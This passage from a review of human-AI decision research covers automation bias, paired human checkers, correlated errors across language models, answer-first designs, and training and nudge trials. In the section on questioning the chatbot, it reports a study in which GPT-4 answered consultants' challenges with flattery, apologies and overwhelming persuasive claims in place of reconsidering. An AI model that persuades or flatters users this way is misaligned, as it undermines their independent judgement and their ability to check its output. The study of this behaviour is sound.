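| Always | 85% | 100% | 85% | 85% |

If she always copies, her agreement adds nothing to what the AI's answer already told us.

A hospital could easily miss the problem. As she copies the AI more, the tree's decisions get worse, but she becomes more accurate herself, disagreements become rarer, and the hospital spends less on tiebreakers. The hospital would notice the decline only if it followed up cases on which she and the AI had agreed, and it has the least reason to reopen those cases.

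### The test on ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by re-analysing ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Two datasets covered skin cancer and two covered lesions seen during colonoscopy. The others covered deepfakes, news headlines, fake hotel reviews, the sentiment of beer and book reviews, and criminal rearrest.

For each case, the researchers took the judgements people had made without AI, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

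The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The intervals for four individual datasets included zero, so the consistent direction across all ten is more convincing than any single result.

Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap. In 16 further comparisons, people also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a marked region of the image. The tree did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three. Those three were all on fake hotel reviews, where people without help were right only 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. With those figures, the formula puts the tree at about 70%, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing often votes against the AI when it is right. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, the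 formula gives about 95%.

The tiebreaker's skill made a large difference in the five studies that tested the same people with and without AI. When one of the most accurate people broke ties for the least accurate, the tree beat AI-as-adviser by 17 points. When one of the least accurate people broke ties, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse, depending on the first person's skill. This suggests a hospital should let junior doctors judge first and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

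Disagreements required a tiebreaker in 22% of cases for book reviews, 49% for hotel reviews and 20% for experts viewing colonoscopy videos. AI-as-adviser never uses a second person, so part of the tree's gain may come simply from using more human judgements. A fairer test would also give AI-as-adviser a second person in some cases. The extra judgements are unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because in the companion paper the tree beat three-person votes that used more human judgements than it did.

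The larger limitation is that nobody in these studies used the tree. The people whose judgements served as tiebreaks did not know that anyone had disagreed. In a hospital, the tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed, and might guess which gave which answer. The first doctor might also take less care, knowing that a colleague would step in. Many of the participants in the non-medical studies were members of the public recruited online, and some of the AI systems were weak by current standards. The one that judged headlines was right only 52% of the time, counting its "unsure" answers as wrong. A field trial would be needed to show whether the tree still improves accuracy in ordinary work.

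### When the AI is wrong

Despite its higher average accuracy, the tree has a serious weakness when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was 11.9 points less accurate than AI-as-adviser and 17.2 points less accurate than people who had no AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases it was 10.4 points more accurate than AI-as-adviser.

This weakness comes from the design, because when the AI is wrong, the tree gets the case right only if both people do. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right in only 64% of these cases, so one of them working alone would do better.

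In the earlier example, a radiologist notices a faint tumour on an image that the software scores as normal. In the tree, she records her suspicion without seeing the score, so it can't influence her. But because she and the software disagree, the image goes to a colleague, who, at the measured rates, would agree with the software 53% of the time. With AI-as-adviser, the radiologist would have kept her correct judgement 80% of the time.

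That 80% applies only to disagreements in these ten datasets, and in several of them people had recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. It may therefore differ from what the experiments found, where wrong advice often misled doctors. The main fault of AI-as-adviser in these datasets was under-reliance, since people rejected two-thirds of the right advice that contradicted them. The tree improves average accuracy largely by making better use of an AI that is usually right. A hospital that is mainly worried about commission errors should not adopt it specifically to prevent them.

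A hospital can, however, choose which kind of error it would rather make. Many AI systems give a probability, and the hospital decides how high it must be before the system counts an image as suspicious. If it sets this threshold so low that the AI flags every image, the tree clears a woman only when both people say she is healthy. If it sets the threshold so high that the AI flags nothing, the tree recalls her only when both people suspect cancer. Thresholds in between trade missed cancers against false alarms. (Breast-screening programmes already use arbitration when two readers disagree.)

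### Whether a second AI counts as independent

People also share mistakes with each other. Berger and colleagues found in their companion paper that, in five of the six datasets, two people's decisions were more alike than a person's and the machine's, even after allowing for chance agreement. This helps explain why the tree beat a vote of three people, since replacing one voter with a machine made the votes less alike.

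Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found a similar pattern when doctors and five language models named possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, a single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The models agreed with each other more than with the doctors, especially when both answers were wrong. Open-ended questions also make agreement more informative, because two people who are both wrong can give different diagnoses, which shows that their answers need checking.

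A second AI would be much cheaper than a second doctor, but what it adds depends on how often both systems make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p and q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

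The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from related errors. The same formula applies to any two judges who choose between two answers. If two AI systems are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong in about 2.3% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 6.8%.

That was the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models from the same family when they judged claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered it to 0.26, which in our example would reduce shared errors from 6.8% to 5.6%. The benefit was even smaller in their own data, where the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' activity, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A buyer would do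 better to choose the second system for its accuracy than because it comes from a different family.

For comparison, the pooled results from the ten datasets imply a correlation of very roughly 0.15 between a person's errors and an AI's. Both were wrong in about 10% of cases, compared with the roughly 7% expected if their errors were unrelated. The tasks were different, so this is only a hint that a person is the more independent partner.

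Other studies measured how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

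Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have a larger proportion of their errors in common, even when different companies built them. The mistakes these models still make are therefore harder for a second model to catch. Two better models are not necessarily wrong together more often, though, because each also makes fewer mistakes.

Newer models' errors are also correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from mid-2026. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), though some of those problems may have had faulty answer keys. In a group of 15 models, the correlation between errors on a mixed set of tests was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

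Adding more models doesn't solve this either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Because their errors overlapped, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. By the same measure, simulated panels of ten people gave the equivalent of 4 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. The comparison is rough, because the study counted as right whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen.

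On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

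A second AI can still be useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong, which gives a person a reason to check. Its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent person's would be. A human second opinion can also lose its independence if both doctors consult the same chatbot about the case before they answer.

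## Experiments on second opinions and the order of advice

The hybrid confirmation tree gets its accuracy from two people who judge a case separately. In many workplaces, the second person instead watches the same screen as the first, or the first person sees a colleague's opinion next to the AI's answer and still makes the decision. Experiments have tested these arrangements with live participants, along with designs that change when the AI's answer appears, and the results are much less encouraging than the formula.

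### Two people at one display

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a crew of two makes fewer automation errors than one person. Skitka describes the design in the NASA report. The 144 students did the simulated flying task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same display and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. As before, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

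On average, the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone.

Two independent observers should have done far better. If either could alert the other, a crew would miss an event only when both people missed it. If each person alone would miss 31% of the unannounced events, the crew would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events instead of 1.85. Wrong instructions followed would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8. An experiment with 48 crews and 48 individuals might not detect a small benefit, but it would probably detect one that large.

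The students in a pair were not independent, because they read the same messages. When the aid stayed silent, neither had a cue to look at the gauges, and when it gave a wrong instruction, both saw it before either had checked. Each may also have left the watching to the other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when they watched for brief flashes on a screen. The error counts don't show which cause mattered more. A co-pilot who saw only the gauges, and not the aid's messages, would come closer to giving a second opinion.

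Trained crews might work together better than students do. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

### A second opinion beside the AI's answer

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) supplied a separate opinion, which nobody in the crew experiment had formed. They ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their analysis plan before they collected the data. The participants were online workers (428, 516 and 336 in the three experiments), who each decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI's answer appeared beside every review and was right on 15 of the 20.

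To obtain second opinions, the researchers first had 34 other workers judge the reviews without the AI. They then picked the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. In the first experiment, one group of participants saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw the answer of a worker from one of these sets on every review.

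The second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. Where the second opinions usually matched the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the AI was wrong on only five of the 20 reviews, so the average participant gained 0.6 correct answers on those five and lost 0.9 on the other 15. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. At these rates, a second opinion on every case would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

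The participants seem to have used disagreement as a general warning about the AI. They became less likely to follow the AI when a second opinion contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong, but no more likely to follow it when the second opinion agreed.

The second opinions themselves caused part of the problem. Each review had only two possible answers, so we can calculate the accuracy of the three groups of workers from how often they agreed with the AI.

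| Workers who gave the second opinions | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Their own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI most | 82% | 60% | 72% |
| Agreed about half the time | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| Agreed with the AI least | 31% | 27% | 42% |

The best set was slightly less accurate than the AI, the middle set was close to chance, and the last set was worse than chance. A hospital would not ask people with such low accuracy for a second opinion.

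The participants also worked fast. In the first experiment, the median person finished in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words. Most participants can't have read the reviews in full, and someone who hasn't read a review has little to go on except the advice. A radiologist who has studied an image might weigh a colleague's view differently, so the findings apply better to hurried labelling work than to medicine.

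In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another worker and others that they came from another AI. Both groups saw the same human answers, and the label made no significant difference to how people used them. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and in two of those groups accuracy was significantly lower than in the group that saw none.

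Lu et al. suggest that a second AI could give the second opinion when no colleague is available. Their experiment supports this only in terms of how people react to that opinion, and a real second AI would often make the same mistakes as the first.

### Second opinions on request

The trouble in both experiments came mostly from second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. In the third experiment, participants therefore saw a second opinion only if they pressed a button, which the researchers hoped they would do mainly when the AI was wrong.

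Across everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and neither over-reliance nor accuracy changed significantly. But most people never pressed it. Of those whose second opinions would usually have matched the AI, only 34% (31 people) ever asked for one. The researchers compared these 31 with similar people from the group that had no button. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

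The result was worse when the second opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI least. The 44 people who asked for those opinions also followed fewer wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones.

Lu and colleagues offer two reasons why asking may have helped the 31. The first is that people asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (on 51% of those reviews) than when it was right (47%), but that gap is too small to explain much. The second is more convincing. Workers who usually matched the AI seldom contradicted it when it was right, so they misled people less. They were also the only group with reasonable accuracy.

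Comparing only the people who asked has a more basic problem. The researchers assigned the button at random, but participants chose whether to press it. Those who pressed it had less education and knew less about programming than those who did not. The researchers allowed for such differences by pairing each person with someone who had given similar answers to a questionnaire and a short reasoning test, but they could not pair people on anything they hadn't measured, such as how much a person already doubted the AI. People who doubt the AI are more likely to ask for a second opinion, and also more likely to reject a wrong answer without one. The group without the button must have included doubters too, but the researchers could not identify them from their behaviour.

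The sample is also small. Thirty-one people each saw five wrong answers, which makes 155 decisions, so the 14-point difference amounts to about 22 decisions. The comparison between everyone who had the button and everyone who did not is more reliable, and it shows no benefit.

The closest test with experts reverses the roles, so that the AI gives the second opinion. In *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), more than 300 medical professionals answered first and then saw an AI's advice, in six settings that included knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. The advice raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice. These results suggest that under-reliance is not limited to online workers in a hurry, though the study didn't test what doctors would do with a colleague's opinion and an AI's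 opinion side by side.

### Answering before the advice appears

The professionals in that study worked in an answer-first design, the best-known form of cognitive forcing. In this design, a person studies the case and records her own answer before seeing the AI's, which would ordinarily be on the screen from the start. She then makes a final decision. Recording her own answer first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure we see and adjust it too little.

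Public bodies often show officials the automated advice before they make a judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its estimate, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove over-reliance, since many of the other estimates may be sound. But because officials never have to state their own judgement, nobody can tell how often they form one.

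In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on a task where participants received AI suggestions for finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and swapping it for something similar with less. Forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better than people who saw its suggestion straight away, though they still followed some of the bad suggestions.

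In the same experiment, people tended to like and trust a design less if they performed better with it, so a company that lets its staff choose may end up with a less effective one. People high in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, gained the most. Someone who dislikes such thinking can presumably type in any answer to make the advice appear.

Agudo and colleagues tried the same idea on criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults each judged three defendants after reading seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly for the first two defendants and wrongly for the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a verdict. The other group gave a verdict before seeing the rating.

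*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module that summarises the experiment, reports that when the AI was wrong, people who made their own judgement before seeing its advice were nearly twice as likely to be right as those who saw the advice first. It adds that those who saw the advice first did better when the AI was right.

Part of this advantage is automatic, because advice that hasn't appeared yet can't affect a verdict. Keeping a correct answer after learning that the AI disagrees is harder. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. The researchers had told them that the program was right 68% of the time, which may have made it easy to ignore. But wrong feedback still misled the radiographers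 tested by Rainey and colleagues.

Committing to an answer before seeing advice seems to reduce the advice's influence without eliminating it. This makes people more likely to keep their first answer, whether it is right or wrong, so whether it helps depends on how often they are right compared with the AI. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, Green and Chen asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or never saw one.

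### Showing the advice only some of the time

A designer can go further and show the AI's answer only when it seems to be needed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested three versions of this approach. Members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every block of 40, an accuracy of 92.5%.

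In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs and had to request it by pressing a key for the rest. They requested it for 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to request its answer, because they sometimes went without advice that would have corrected them. When the AI was wrong, they did better on the pairs where they had not requested its answer. When they had requested it, they tended to follow it, probably because they made requests when they were unsure.

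In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs and were then less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the score when they already doubted the answer. People can therefore make a request because they are unsure in one system and because they distrust the AI in another, and a designer who wants to reduce over-reliance needs to know which.

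The last experiment, with 86 people, combined answering first with selective advice. Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change it. The table compares this design with one that showed the AI's answer from the start. The figures are percentages of all decisions.

| Type of error | Advice always shown | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
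|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 5.58 | 4.01 |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 2.12 | 0.90 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.92 |
| All errors | 7.70 | 6.83 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice or showing it selectively can make people less likely to over-rely on the advice they see, but more likely to under-rely on it. When people given advice in these ways disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time. They were also less likely to agree with correct advice than people who saw it from the start.

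In the table's totals, by contrast, fewer decisions went against a correct AI answer, mainly because people had usually reached the same answer alone. More decisions matched a wrong AI answer, 2.82% instead of 2.12%. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake, so nothing on the screen prompted her to look again. A border agency would care more about these totals than about how people treated the advice they saw. But the difference in wrong answers is only about 24 decisions out of 3,440, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

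The participants were fairly good at judging when to defer to the AI. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 59% of cases where it was right and 16% where it was wrong, compared with 34% and 20% in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Their final answers were 93.2% accurate, compared with about 88% for their first answers and 92.5% for the AI alone. This was not significantly better than the accuracy achieved with advice always on the screen.

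None of the participants checked faces for a living. The AI gave only three wrong answers per block, so the experiments could also have missed real effects on over-reliance. When an AI is this much more accurate than its users, though, the larger risk is that they will reject its correct answers.

### Questioning the chatbot

People who use a chatbot often check an answer by asking the chatbot about it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, examined what happens when they do. The researchers analysed logs of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to validate its output. The consultants had to study a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They wrote 4,339 prompts in all. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244,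 which may include those who did not try to check the answers.)

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how the AI's replies changed as the consultants pushed back. At first they contained more statistics and analysis supporting the original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of more effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that much of the data was unrequested, and that its volume could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement.

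Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if several brands were reasonable investments, a model that defended its recommendation with more reasons may have responded as a good analyst would. We also can't tell from logs of replies whether the consultants made worse recommendations than they would have otherwise. The study is therefore better evidence of how one model responded to challenges than of any harm its responses caused.

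Still, this way of checking can fail without flattery and with chatbots other than GPT-4. A reply to a challenge is informative only if right and wrong answers lead to different replies. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time and, when challenged, stands by 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If it stands by an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 85% to 87%. In the earlier example of an AI with the same accuracy, independent agreement from a person raised the probability to 95.8%.

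A newer model that changes its answer more easily when a user questions it would not necessarily be a better check. If it abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones, the change would reflect only the user's doubts.

The chatbot, like an informed checker, also has its first answer available when it replies. Opening a new conversation removes that influence, but the same model will probably repeat many of its mistakes. Walsh reports that the researchers advise employees to check facts outside the chat. They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. These could find errors that a tired consultant would miss, though they have the usual limits of a second AI. For the clothing brands, a consultant could check the company's own sales figures or ask a colleague who had not seen the chatbot's recommendation.

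## Experiments on training, warnings and prompts

Unlike delaying or hiding the AI's answer, training tries to change the person who uses it. Institutions use the word "training" for four different things. An AI-literacy course teaches a radiologist what AI systems can do and how they fail, and is meant to correct her expectations. A warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow bad automated advice, is meant to make her more vigilant. Practice with a system that fails gives her direct experience of its errors, which should change how she checks its output. Feedback on how many wrong suggestions she accepted should change her mind if she thinks she would have noticed them.

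Few randomised experiments have compared people who received training, warnings or prompts with people who did not, and most of the recent ones tested school students or online volunteers. The 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, can't show whether training helps, because all of its doctors had received AI training. Feedback that tells people when they have accepted wrong advice has the least evidence, since researchers have tended to combine it with practice.

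### AI-literacy courses and warnings

The most direct test of AI literacy training is Puppart and Aru's (2025) *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned high-school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce that figure, but it led students to ignore more of the right recommendations.

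A student who learns that ChatGPT makes mistakes still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. To find out, she has to solve the puzzle herself, and the text did not make her better at solving puzzles.

Longer and more practical teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that middle-school students handled a chatbot's answers better in a science task after a two-hour workshop. The paper recommends teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI, and measuring both what students do and what they say about themselves. The study did not test whether the habits lasted or carried over to other tasks.

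A control group matters as much as a good measure. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some American adults learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training. They scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a control group. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, possibly because both groups had read about AI's limitations. Without the control group, readers might have attributed the whole fall to the role-play. The experiment then measured how easily an AI could persuade people, which is different from measuring whether they accept wrong advice.

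Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy scores overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. The participants already differed in how much they knew about AI, so that knowledge may not have caused the overconfidence. Still, employers can't assume that staff who know more about AI need less protection against over-trust.

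Warnings have a mixed record. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse during the session. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In the experiment with two-person flight crews, however, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Those students could check any instruction they doubted against accurate gauges.

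A series of experiments in Berlin shows that some training reduces errors caused by automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is too pessimistic if it means that no training reduces these errors.

### Practice with a system that fails

The Berlin experiments used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and suggested a repair. The operator could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Most faults had distinctive symptoms, so a careful operator could usually tell whether the diagnosis was right.

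Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to false diagnoses during training and only told the others that the aid might fail. Those who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful while the aid reported no fault. The experiment is good evidence about checking, but only five participants (about 21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to show whether this exposure made that error less common.

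Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They warned all 23 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told each student how many faults they had detected. In the test, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. 80% of the students who had only been warned did not notice, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced missed faults in practice.

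When the aid missed another fault, three faults later, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). By then the warned students had experienced a real miss themselves, and that one experience seems to have narrowed the gap when the warning had not.

The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with missed alarms were no less likely to follow it. They had looked at the instruments more often while the aid was silent (19 clicks a minute instead of 14), but they checked no more thoroughly when it gave a diagnosis.

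*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides better evidence on how often people follow wrong diagnoses. In its second experiment, 88 engineering students used the aid, which gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session and half of them another at the beginning. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

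| Experiment | Failure met beforehand | Effect on checking | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | False diagnoses | More checking of diagnoses, but not of a silent system | Too few errors to tell |
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | Missed faults | More checking of a silent system, but not of diagnoses | Fewer omissions at the first missed fault; no change in following a wrong diagnosis |
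| Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch | One false diagnosis | 97.4% of the necessary readings checked, instead of 92.0% | 2 of 44 followed a wrong diagnosis, instead of 9 of 44 |

The students learned about the particular fault they had seen. This is reasonable, because an aid with a faulty alarm may still diagnose well. A course for radiologists would therefore need to include both tumours that the software misses and healthy tissue that it marks.

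More checking doesn't always prevent the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the larger experiment, five had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A supervisor reading the computer's log would have found that all five had done their checks.

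How far this applies to medicine depends on whether doctors have something to check the advice against. The Berlin students could usually find out whether a diagnosis was right by reading two to four instruments. A radiologist has no instrument that shows whether a faint mass is cancer. Practice may teach her to look again, but she still needs the skill to judge what she sees. Neither of the two later Berlin studies measured how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so exposure to failures may also have made them reject good advice, as the text on ChatGPT did.

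### The 2026 trial of a prompt and a traffic light

The team that ran the Pakistan trial has since tested an addition to training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both arms of the trial, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

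Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw, in the same panel, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating and coloured light for each case. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in graded the answers for diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016).

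Three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. According to the trial's registration, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was the model whose advice was under review. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 85% and two models were 95% confident, the third model's confidence would have to be below 65% for the light to turn red.

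The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so a doctor can't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt. At most, it reminds her that the chatbot makes mistakes and prompts her to check more. The light is a second opinion from machines and differs from case to case. If it turned red on the three flawed recommendations, the doctors could have improved simply by following it, which would mean deferring to one automated adviser instead of another.

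Every doctor in the treatment group got both the accuracy figure and the light, so we can't tell how much of the 7.6 points came from each. A trial could separate their effects by giving one group neither addition, one the accuracy figure alone, one the light alone, and one both. It would also help to include some cases where the light is misleading, because doctors who had learned to think for themselves would overrule it.

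Other experiments give some reason to think the light accounted for more of the effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing an AI's confidence in each answer helped people follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Detailed explanations did not immediately change how much people relied on the AI.

Extra information can also make people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 68% to 77%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 44% to 35%. Decisions improved overall only because the AI was right 75% of the time. At those acceptance and rejection rates, the fuller display would make decisions worse overall if the AI were right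 less than about 47% of the time.

The nudge trial's average leaves the same question open, because a score over all six cases doesn't show whether doctors resisted the bad advice or made better use of the good. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than a chatbot's own mistakes, which other models often share. A shared mistake could get an orange or even a green light, and a doctor who had come to rely on the light would be less likely to question the advice.

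### Cadets and clinicians

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias in military personnel. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined whether future officers, who already have relevant training, are less prone to this bias than other people their age. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries, including the United States, who had been to university.

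Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI then usually gave a recommendation, and the person could change their answer. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

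Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected right advice about as often as the public did (44.4% and 45.1%), but these figures are hard to interpret. Half of the recommendations were right, so the figures imply that about nine in ten right recommendations did not change the person's answer. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the 516 rounds they count for the cadets are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets received any AI advice. Many of the people counted as rejecting right advice had probably given the right answer already.

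The evidence for the gap in following wrong advice is stronger, but training is only one possible cause. West Point selects its students, and they had chosen a career in which recognising aircraft might matter. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, whereas the public got 52%, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

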